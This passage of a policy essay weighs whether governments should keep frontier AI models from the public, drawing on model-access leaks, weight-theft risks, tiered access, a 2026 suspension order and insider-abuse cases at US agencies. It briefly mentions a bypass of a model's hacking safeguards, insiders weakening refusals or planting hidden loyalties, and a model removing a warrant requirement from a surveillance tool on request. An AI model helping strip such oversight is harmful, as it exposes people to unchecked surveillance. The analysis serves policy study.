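Even with no open-weight rivals, closing public access would prevent misuse only as long as outsiders could not get in. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations and not to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person with knowledge of the matter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), that person also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the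 model for hacking.

Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report that outsiders had accessed Mythos through a contractor's systems. It had found no sign that the intrusion went beyond that contractor, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The outsiders could send requests to Mythos, but nothing suggests that they copied its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. It is unclear whether the company would have found them without Bloomberg's source. A government lab would also employ contractors, and some would need access to its models.

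An older case shows that a government's secret tools can leak. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers, had a tool called EternalBlue that used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows to run programs on other people's machines across a network. The agency reportedly kept the flaw from Microsoft for more than five years. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

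In May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine on its own, locking files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. A month later the NotPetya attack, which the same governments blamed on Russia's military, also used EternalBlue, and a White House official estimated the damage at $10 billion. The public had no access to EternalBlue until it leaked from the NSA, after which anyone could download it.

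Stolen model weights would be harder to counter than a stolen hacking tool, but weights are also easier to guard against theft. EternalBlue relied on a single flaw, and it became less useful as organisations installed Microsoft's patch. A stolen frontier model could look for new flaws, so no single patch would make it useless, though it would fall behind newer models within a year or so. The weights of a large model take up far more space than a hacking tool, which makes them harder to copy unnoticed. A model can also answer requests from one guarded place, while operators have to send hacking tools out to other people's computers.

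### Would a government guard weights better than a company?

Experts have published more about AI companies' security weaknesses than about how secure a government lab would be. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, brought together about fifty people from industry, academia and government. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants thought many AI companies had security closer to that of universities or start-ups than to that of organisations guarding national secrets. They worried about hackers, dishonest staff and thefts that a company might not notice for a long time. These are opinions from one meeting, and the companies may have improved since. A criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model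 did not get it.

The same publication summarises a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which listed 38 ways to steal or compromise a model's weights. They include bribing or coercing an employee, hacking into the network, tampering with equipment before it arrives and entering the data centre in person. RAND also sorted attackers into five levels, from amateurs with little money to the best-funded national intelligence services. A government lab could be attacked in any of these ways and would have to expect attackers from the highest level.

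Governments have advantages in preventing leaks and theft. They can investigate staff before hiring them, prosecute those who leak, keep computers off the internet, and draw on spy agencies that know how foreign services work. But their record is mixed. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on security tests of weapons systems the Pentagon was developing. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

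These cases concern personnel files and weapons, which agencies did not always protect as closely as their most secret programmes. A government that kept one model at one isolated site would probably guard its weights better than a company that serves millions of customers from many data centres. That advantage would shrink as more agencies used the model, more contractors maintained it, and more classified networks held copies that thieves could target. No one has tested a government lab and a company against the same attackers, so any estimate of the advantage is a guess.

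A theft would also help different people from the ones that closing public access keeps out. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so ordinary criminals would gain nothing. If the thief published the weights, as the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the effect would be the same as an open-weight release of the government's best model.

### What defenders would lose

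Defenders also use frontier models, which can find software flaws for the people who maintain the software as well as for attackers. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos, began with about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, and later added about 150 more. Anthropic aimed to let them repair their systems before hackers had a model of similar ability.

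AISI's tests show why Anthropic was cautious. One test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, finished it in 6 of 10. The later version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Neither simulation had human defenders, so the results do not show how Mythos would do against a company that monitors its network.

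The partners' head start over the public was short. The Decoder reports that in July the open-weight Kimi K3 completed the same network attack in one of ten attempts. It succeeded far less often than Mythos, but an attacker needs only one success and can try again cheaply.

There is some evidence that the partners used the head start. Mediafax quotes a social-media post about a new paper that compared 13 large Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not use Mythos. The comparison suggested that the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The number of flaws found by their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. The estimated gain in disclosures fell to about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China.

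The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because large firms outside China are more like the Glasswing partners. Those firms could also use other strong American models, so the 40% may reflect what Mythos added to tools that everyone else already had. Anthropic chose the partners, which may have been about to spend more on security anyway. The paper counted only the flaws that firms disclosed, which remain dangerous until customers install the patches.

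If a government kept frontier models to itself, it would give up these defensive gains unless it shared access with defenders or did their work for them. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, but that time is useful only to people who can use the stronger model during the lag. Without that access, defenders would be less prepared when attackers got an equally capable open-weight model some months later.

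Defenders could use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions of others. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, thinks this overstates the benefit because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. If he is right, giving both sides the same model favours the attackers, and defenders need a better model or an earlier start to keep up.

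### Tiered access to the strongest models

OpenAI has tried to give defenders that advantage by varying what a model will do depending on who is asking. In December 2025 it was preparing a trusted access programme for security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Its models had solved 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August and 76% in November.

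GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has several tiers of access. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security professionals looser safeguards, and the company said it would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for selected Daybreak customers. OpenAI named security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among its users.

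A test that AISI published in December shows how much capability these tiers restrict. AISI built a small but well-protected company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately including a way to break in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing.

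OpenAI's customers cannot get that performance, because AISI ran the models with their safeguards switched off. The test was also easier than many real attacks. Zero Energy had no security staff who could respond, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

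The results make a strong case for limiting who can use Astra without safeguards, but they do not show that only officials should have that access. Tiered access already denies the unrestricted model to nearly everyone while letting some defenders use it. Government-only access would add protection against customers who defeat the safeguards on the public version and vetted users who turn dishonest. But every company outside the government would lose the model and have to find and fix the flaws in its software without it.

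Tiers also leave out most hospitals and volunteer programmers, because a company that wants to contain a dangerous model has good reason to choose large firms with professional security teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) points to a wave of critical flaws that came to light in October 2026 and to reports that emergency response teams were struggling to keep up. He sees the strain partly as a sign that the system is working, since people are finding and trying to repair the flaws. Fewer defenders with strong models would mean fewer repairs, though it might also mean fewer discoveries for attackers to copy.

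### The suspension of June 2026

The US government briefly came close to closing public access to one company's best models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they lived. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a limited group. The department issued the order under its export powers, and according to the law firm this was the first known American use of those powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

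The company said it had no practical way to apply the order only to foreigners, according to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, and Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his access stopped at 9:59 p.m. The models stayed offline for about 18 days.

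Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. If Anthropic was right, the order withheld an ability that anyone could already get from one of its competitors.

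The suspension is only a partial test of closing public access, because it covered two models from one company and customers could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or a rival's products. By early December, neither Anthropic nor the government appeared to have published an estimate of how much misuse the suspension prevented.

Eighteen days would have been too short to measure the effect of closing access. At the yearly rate of the 832 hacking accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, Anthropic would close about 41 in 18 days across all its models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were new and probably accounted for only a small share of those. The number of accounts Anthropic detects can easily vary by more than that from month to month, and some attackers switch models. Evidence of switching would be more useful. Anthropic could check whether the accounts that made suspicious requests to Fable 5 in early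 June sent them to Opus 4.8 later in the month, and rival companies could look for new customers with the same habits.

The order did show that a government can take a frontier model away from the public within hours and without a new law. But such an order can be indiscriminate, and this one also cut off people who used the models for defence or ordinary work.

### Forecasts of an AI-aided epidemic

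Hacking happens often enough to be counted, but epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident, are so rare that the best available figures are forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate of yearly risk | Chance over ten years at that rate |
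|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI models match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The ten-year figures follow from the yearly ones if the risk stays constant. The smallest epidemic covered by the question would kill 100,000 people, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Most of the experts thought that AI models would not reach the virologists' level until after 2030, but tests for the same study suggested that one of OpenAI's models had already reached it in 2025.

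These numbers are informed opinions, and nobody has a track record of predicting such epidemics that could be used to check them. The question's condition is also a test of knowledge, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that doing well on such a test differs from helping a beginner finish the laboratory work. The experts may have overestimated how readily one leads to the other.

If the median forecasts are roughly right, safeguards and DNA screening would remove about 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of yearly risk that AI adds. Closing public access as well could then prevent at most about 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of that size would mean at least 100 fewer expected deaths a year. Closure would prevent much more if the safeguards worked badly or if governments never required the screening.

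Open-weight models limit how much misuse either safeguards or closing public access can prevent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and a person with a private copy can remove the refusals that remain. AISI cautions that its hacking results don't measure other abilities, so open-weight models' lag in biology could be shorter or longer than the lag it reports for hacking. Screening DNA orders would still work against someone with an open-weight model, because that person has to get the genetic material.

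## What have insiders done with restricted government tools, and what would AI add?

If a government kept frontier models for official use, its own staff and contractors would be best placed to misuse them. The closest evidence is what authorised people have done with laboratory anthrax, a surveillance system and secret hacking software, which the public also could not get. The table compares four cases involving US agencies or their contractors. In the anthrax case, officials concluded that the insider was guilty, but no court tested that conclusion.

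| Case | Insider | Motive | Harm | Time undetected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | A scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory (alleged) | To rescue a failing vaccine programme (alleged) | 5 deaths and 17 other illnesses | About two weeks for the attack, about six years for the alleged sender | Patients' illness, then genetic tests and door records |
| Misuse of NSA surveillance, 1998 to 2011 | 12 civilian and military staff | Mostly to check on partners | Invasion of privacy | From four days to seven years | Audits, admissions, polygraph tests and one complaint |
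| Theft of CIA hacking tools, 2016 | A software developer | Revenge, according to prosecutors | Hundreds of millions of dollars, and danger to CIA staff | Nearly 11 months | Publication by WikiLeaks |
| Sale of exploits, 2022 to 2025 | A defence contractor's general manager | Money | A $35 million loss, and probable attacks on others | About two and a half years | The FBI learned that a foreign broker had the tools |

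### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. Some people died and others fell ill. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a mail-sorting centre in Washington stayed shut for more than two years. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, sent the letters alone. He died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him.

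Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years and kept the flask of spores, labelled RMR-1029, that investigators identified as the parent of the spores in the letters. The department infers his motive largely from his emails. In the summer of 2001 the existing vaccine was failing its potency tests, critics blamed it for veterans' illnesses, and his managers were considering moving him to work on another disease. Within a few months of the attacks, regulators approved the vaccine even though it had not met the original standard.

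The other main evidence concerns opportunity. Fourteen people could enter the rooms that held the flask in the weeks around the two mailings. Ivins spent about 31 hours there outside working hours in September 2001, compared with fewer than nine from January to July combined. He was there alone on the evenings before each mailing and could not explain why he needed to be. The door system recorded these hours at the time, but investigators used the records only afterwards. In the meantime, Ivins, a leading anthrax expert, advised the FBI on the early investigation.

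The FBI asked a National Research Council panel to check its scientific methods, and the panel found weaknesses in this case. Its report, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), concluded that the genetic link between the letters and the flask was "not as conclusive as stated". The spores in the letters could have come from the flask, but some of the shared mutations might have arisen separately, and investigators had not explored that possibility rigorously. The panel also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time the sender needed. The work might have taken two or three days or several months. This weakens the department's argument that only a few experts could have made the spores, and makes it harder to say whether the late evenings provided enough time.

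The panel took no view on anyone's guilt. Its members did not see classified material, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). They agreed with the FBI that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax. The department had traced that strain to 15 American and three foreign laboratories, all of which got it directly or indirectly from the Army institute. So the evidence that the spores came from a laboratory's stock is stronger than the evidence that Ivins sent them. But the panel wanted a closer look at inconsistent traces of the strain from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax.

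### Surveillance of partners at the NSA

In September 2013 the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) told Senator Charles Grassley that it knew of 12 confirmed cases since January 2003 of people deliberately misusing the agency's systems for intercepting communications. In eight of them, the person had targeted a husband, wife, lover or former partner. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone and had the system collect calls on it, which recorded him. One man listened to the calls of several foreign women over about five years. A member of the military searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. Other cases were less personal. In one, a service member looked up a country's telephone numbers to practise its language.

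Audits of search records exposed four cases, all in the same year as the misuse. Auditors found the searches for the former girlfriend's addresses after four days. Five more cases came out when staff admitted them or took polygraph (lie-detector) tests. One of these had stayed hidden from 2004 until 2011, when the man disclosed it shortly before a polygraph. The man who listened to several women's calls was investigated because one of them told another government employee about her suspicions. The inspector general did not explain how the remaining two cases came to light.

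The penalties were light. Seven of the 12 resigned or retired before anyone could discipline them. At least six cases went to the Department of Justice, which declined to prosecute one, and the inspector general's letter mentions no prosecution in the others. An insider deciding whether to spy on a partner might reasonably have expected to lose a job at worst.

### The stolen hacking tools

Joshua Schulte wrote software for the CIA unit that breaks into foreign computers. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes how a quarrel with another developer led managers to move him in March 2016. The next month he used his administrator rights to restore his control of a project he had left. Managers noticed, warned him and ordered the removal of developers' administrator rights. He still had a way in, and on 20 April he copied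 the unit's entire archive of tools and deleted hundreds of log files. He later sent the archive to WikiLeaks.

WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. Wyden, a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee, cites the agency's finding that Schulte took at least 180 gigabytes of information. The leak reduced the CIA's ability to collect intelligence and put its staff and operations in danger. Schulte received his 40-year sentence in February 2024, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

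Like Schulte, Peter Williams copied tools that a whole unit had built. He was the general manager of a defence contractor whose hacking software was meant only for the US government and selected allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted stealing eight components of exploits, programs that use a software flaw to get into a device. He sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million and received $1.3 million. Prosecutors said in the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* (October 2025) that the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", but they named none. Williams was sentenced in February 2026.

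In October 2024 the FBI told the contractor, Trenchant, that a foreign broker had some of its tools. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the company had Williams oversee the internal inquiry and then fired one of his subordinates. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*, the inquiry concluded that there had been no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee's improper use of one machine. The FBI interviewed Williams in July 2025 as part of its own investigation, and he kept selling tools afterward.

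Innocent people were blamed in both the exploit case and the anthrax investigation. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while his subordinate was blamed for what Williams had done. In 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same Army institute as Ivins. Investigators cleared Hatfill only after genetic tests pointed to a flask he had never had access to.

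### How common is insider abuse?

The anthrax letters are the only case for which official figures give both the number of alleged offenders and the number of people with access. The department counted one alleged offender among the 14 people who could then enter the rooms where the flask was kept. It also counted 131 people who had access to those rooms at some point since 1997, and 246 who had access to a second building where scientists used the same spores. Some people are in both of these larger groups.

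The one-in-14 figure shows how far investigators had narrowed the list of suspects. They counted the people in this laboratory because they already believed the spores came from it. Estimating how often insiders attack would require counting everyone who handled dangerous germs, including in laboratories where nothing happened. The department's account doesn't include that count.

A cruder estimate counts attacks over time. If the letters were an insider's work, they are the only known American attack of their kind in the 25 years since 2001. A standard calculation shows that one attack in 25 years is compatible with a true average anywhere from one every four or five years to one every thousand years. The estimate is also too high because the count starts in the year of the attack. The range is too wide to be of much use for predicting the next 25 years.

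The NSA's 12 cases over ten years and eight months are more numerous, but the inspector general did not tell Grassley how many people could use the systems. As an illustration, if 10,000 people had access each year, there was about one confirmed case a year for every 10,000 of them. If 30,000 had access, the rate was about 0.4. At those rates, a government that gave 100,000 officials a frontier model could expect roughly four to 11 confirmed cases a year, assuming they behaved like NSA staff and the checks were as good. Most cases would probably involve one person prying on another, which is a serious wrong but very different from an anthrax attack.

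Nobody can calculate a rate of insider misuse for the CIA or the contractor from the published records. The CIA treats the size of its hacking groups as secret, and the classified information Schulte sent a reporter from jail included the number of employees in some of them.

All these numbers are minimums, because they include only abuse that someone found and an authority confirmed. The CIA admitted in its report that if a hostile state had received the tools and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss", according to a passage quoted in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The agency said the same would be true of most of the data on its operational systems. The stolen files were on a system without proper auditing or monitoring of users, according to TechTarget, and the CIA learned of the theft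 when WikiLeaks announced it.

The NSA's own figures also suggest that audits miss some misuse. One offence came to light seven years later, through a confession. People who lie successfully in a polygraph, or who leave before their next one, may never be counted. The 12 cases also exclude careless searches and allegations that the inspector general could not confirm.

There are probably more cases of insider misuse than are known, and the gap likely varies by type of harm. Few deadly letter attacks can have gone unnoticed, although investigators may blame the wrong person. Copying a file or running a search on an ex-girlfriend is easier to miss because there is no visible victim. Theft of a frontier model would be similarly easy to miss because the original would still be in place.

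### What one insider could do with a frontier model

Most of these insiders were limited by their own time or by their dependence on other people's work. The NSA employee had to listen to the women's calls himself. Schulte and Williams took tools that teams had built, and needed WikiLeaks or a broker to do anything with them. A frontier model would loosen these limits by different amounts in surveillance, hacking and biology.

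AI would probably change surveillance most. A model can transcribe, translate and summarise intercepted calls, so an analyst who once had time to follow nine telephone numbers could follow thousands. In Mali, a consultant built a SIM-card monitoring system with Claude's help, an example of how much one person can now do. An insider at an intelligence agency would not have to collect the data, because the agency already has it.

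An unrestricted model could let an insider make new hacking tools as well as steal existing ones. Williams took eight components over about three years, and the contractor could list them and tell its customers. An employee with access to GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would have the model that took over AISI's test network, though a real company might have security staff to resist an attack. The employee also wouldn't need to take anything out of the building, and stolen files often give insiders away.

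What AI would add is hardest to judge in biology. The department cleared many people in the anthrax case partly because they lacked the skill. At a commercial laboratory that had received some of the spores, 42 people had entered the relevant rooms, but fewer than 20 could have worked with anthrax. The others were administrators, animal handlers, maintenance workers and quality inspectors. If a model had taught the others what the scientists knew, the number of capable suspects there would have slightly more than doubled. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a model from mid-2025 would have had a much smaller effect.

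Models have improved since, and the people to worry about are trained experts. A microbiologist with access to a dangerous germ could use a model to fill a gap in a related speciality, and DNA screening would do little to stop someone who already has the germ. Most employees of an AI lab have no access to dangerous germs, and most biodefence scientists would have no reason to use an unrestricted model for hacking. The risk is greatest when the government gives one person both an unrestricted model and dangerous materials.

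Even with the best advice, the sender of the anthrax letters would have needed spores, equipment and time alone. Drying anthrax is forbidden, so anyone who saw it would have asked questions. An AI model cannot give someone privacy in a laboratory, but it might shorten the time they need there by preventing mistakes.

### Losing the colleagues who might object

Large projects have an unplanned safeguard because they need many people, any of whom may refuse, ask questions or report what they see. One government employee ended five years of eavesdropping at a foreign post by passing on a woman's suspicion. Schulte's managers noticed that he had restored his own access rights, though they failed to stop the theft. If one person with a model can do what used to take ten, fewer colleagues will be in a position to notice misuse.

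A model's refusals can replace part of this check. A model could decline to search for an ex-wife's messages or to plan an attack on a civilian network, at any hour and with no career at risk. How well this works depends on the model's training, which the government could change in its own version. Claude Gov already refuses fewer requests than the public models because officials do legitimate work on dangerous subjects. Refusals are also unreliable, as the consultant in Mali found when Claude removed a warrant requirement on request. A programmer might have removed it too, but could also have told someone about the request.

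The people who train and maintain a model would have more power than those who only use it. They might weaken its refusals, copy its weights or build in a hidden loyalty to one person. Schulte was one of a small number of administrators, and his theft did far more damage than most NSA analysts' searches. The number of ordinary users is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

A model would also complicate investigations. In the 2001 anthrax case, investigators could rule out people who lacked the skill to make the spores. That reasoning would be weaker if any suspect could have had expert help from a model. But a record of each suspect's requests to the model might have settled within days some of the questions that took the FBI six years.

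### Logging every request

A government that runs a model on its own computers can record every question and answer. This is an advantage over older tools, because a request to a model may describe what the person is trying to do, while a door record only shows that someone was in a room. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic used such records to reconstruct the hackers' work step by step.

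The small number of users would make the records easier to check. Suppose 10,000 officials each make 100 requests a day, and a screening program wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. The program would produce about 100 false alarms a day, which a modest team could investigate. A public service with a thousand times as many requests would produce about 100,000. The screening program could be an AI model, so the government would not need a large staff to read the records.

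Misuse is hard to detect because official work often resembles it. A biodefence scientist has good reason to ask how to purify anthrax, and a member of a military hacking unit has good reason to ask for an exploit. A program that flagged dangerous subjects would constantly flag these people. To catch misuse, it would have to judge whether a request fitted the person's assigned task, which is much harder. In one of the 12 cases, the NSA's system blocked an employee from searching his own home number because it belonged to an American, but let him search his foreign girlfriend's number because nothing checked why he wanted the information.

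Records are also of little use unless someone independent controls them. According to the department's account, door records captured Ivins's hours while he was still working on the spores, but nobody compared them with his assignments in time to prevent the letters. Schulte could delete logs because he had administrator rights on the system that held them. Trenchant put the thief in charge of investigating the theft. These failures had ordinary causes, such as a lack of staff time, weak separation of duties or trust in a senior colleague, and a more capable model would not remove these causes.

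The best evidence for logging is the NSA's four audit cases. All four came to light in the same calendar year as the misuse, while the worst of the other cases took years. Four cases are too few to prove that audits work better, and the auditors may have caught only careless users. But the cases suggest that regular checks by people outside the user's team find some abuse quickly. An agency would have to fund such checks for as long as the model was in use.

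### Private labs have insiders too

Keeping frontier models under private companies' control would not eliminate insider risk. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, alleging that he hid a recording device in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

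OpenAI found the device on 30 September, about two days after someone had installed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). It was plugged into the back of a television in a room that executives used. Prosecutors also rely on chatbot records. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, an account linked to the engineer's spouse allegedly asked how to build, hide and remotely access an audio recorder. The public documents don't identify the chatbot or show that it designed the device. If the allegation is true, AI gave an engineer some help with a fairly simple device, and the chat records gave prosecutors evidence they could use.

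An earlier case reportedly lasted much longer. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the data centres where Google trains its AI models. He allegedly copied them between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two companies in China, according to the indictment as described in HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. Clayton, who heads the White House's AI task force, told CNBC in October that both commercial and state-sponsored espionage "are realities", according to Asianet Newsable. He did not say that a state was behind the OpenAI case.

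Private labs already face insider misuse, so only the additional risk at a government lab counts against closing public access. Governments can vet staff more intrusively than private labs can, use polygraphs and threaten long prison sentences. Schulte's 40-year sentence would deter some people. But vetting did not keep Schulte out, and the Department of Justice believes that Ivins kept his access to anthrax despite severe mental illness.

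The larger difference is that while a dishonest engineer at a company could steal weights or business secrets, a dishonest official might combine the model with intercepted messages, police files, access to foreign networks or a pathogen laboratory. That combination already exists wherever agencies use commercial models on classified networks. Closing public access would increase this risk only if officials got a stronger or less restricted model than they can buy now, or if more officials got access to a model.

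Abuse might also become harder to learn about afterwards. OpenAI publicly confirmed the recording device within two weeks of finding it. The CIA finished its report on the stolen tools in October 2017, and the public saw part of it in 2020 because prosecutors had used it as evidence at Schulte's trial. Wyden argued that Congress was wrong to exempt intelligence agencies from the basic cybersecurity rules that other federal agencies must follow. A government AI lab inside an intelligence agency might inherit the exemption.

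## What happens when an agency misuses a tool it is allowed to have?

Schulte, Williams and the NSA staff who spied on their partners all broke their employers' rules, and their employers wanted them to stop. Agency misuse is harder to notice because the people involved are usually doing work their supervisors assigned. Two well-documented precedents involve tools the public could not get: the FBI's searches of intercepted messages, which a court supervised, and Pegasus, spyware whose maker sold it only to governments. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the same problem for frontier models.

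### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect the electronic messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. This affects hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Agencies may not target Americans, but when an American writes to a foreign target, the message is stored with the rest. FBI, CIA and NSA staff can then search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address, again without a warrant. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally sits in secret, approves the rules for collecting and searching messages.

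The FBI's main rule was that a search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In April 2022 the court described more than 278,000 improper searches in a ruling that the government published, with deletions, in May 2023. Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, places them in a single year, whereas press reports in 2023 mostly placed them in 2020 and early 2021. Even spread over three years, they would average more than 250 a day.

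One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department lawyers later found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign activity to justify a search. Agents also looked up 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder, as well as people suspected of storming the Capitol in January 2021. According to a letter from civil liberties groups, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, the people searched for also included members of Congress, their staff and journalists.

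The total probably counts search terms, not decisions. If so, the donor search was one request that added about 19,000 to the total, and 15 requests of that size would account for all of it. The number of agents who made a bad decision could therefore be much smaller than 278,000. The total is still far larger than the 12 deliberate abuses that the NSA confirmed over more than ten years.

Few FBI agents seem to have acted for personal reasons. The bureau blamed confusion about the rule and the design of its software, which searched Section 702 messages unless the agent opted out. Anyone in the office could break the rule by accident while running a routine background check. A polygraph would not have caught people who broke it this way, because they had nothing to hide.

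Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division found the violations by reviewing the FBI's search records, and they had to report them to the court. The FBI belongs to the same department, but these lawyers did not run its investigations. Their reviews worked, though slowly. The public learned of the donor search a year or more after the court did, and most of the people whose names agents entered have probably never heard about it.

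### What changed after the violations

In 2021 and 2022 the FBI reversed the software's default, so that agents must choose to include Section 702 messages. It also began to require a lawyer's approval before anyone searched for 100 or more terms at once, and a senior official's approval for sensitive names such as politicians. In April 2024 Congress barred most searches meant only to find evidence of an ordinary crime. The House voted 212 to 212 on a proposal to require a warrant, and the tie defeated it.

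By the government's count, the number of FBI search terms linked to Americans fell from up to 3.4 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. The fall in the first year is exaggerated, because a single hacking investigation produced more than half of the 2021 total and the government then stopped counting repeated terms. But the tenfold drop between 2023 and 2024 is probably real. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress in 2026 that more than 99% of searches complied with the rules. At the 2024 volume, a 1% error rate would mean about 55 improper searches a year.

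Those figures may leave out a whole type of search. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of a ruling that the government has not released. The court reportedly criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages in the results of a broader search without logging this as a search. Auditors who rely on the log would miss such cases, which would also be missing from the annual count. Macon dates the ruling to 17 March 2026 and says the legal deadline for publishing it passed on 13 September. The article argues for tighter limits. Because the ruling is secret, outsiders cannot tell how often agencies used the filters.

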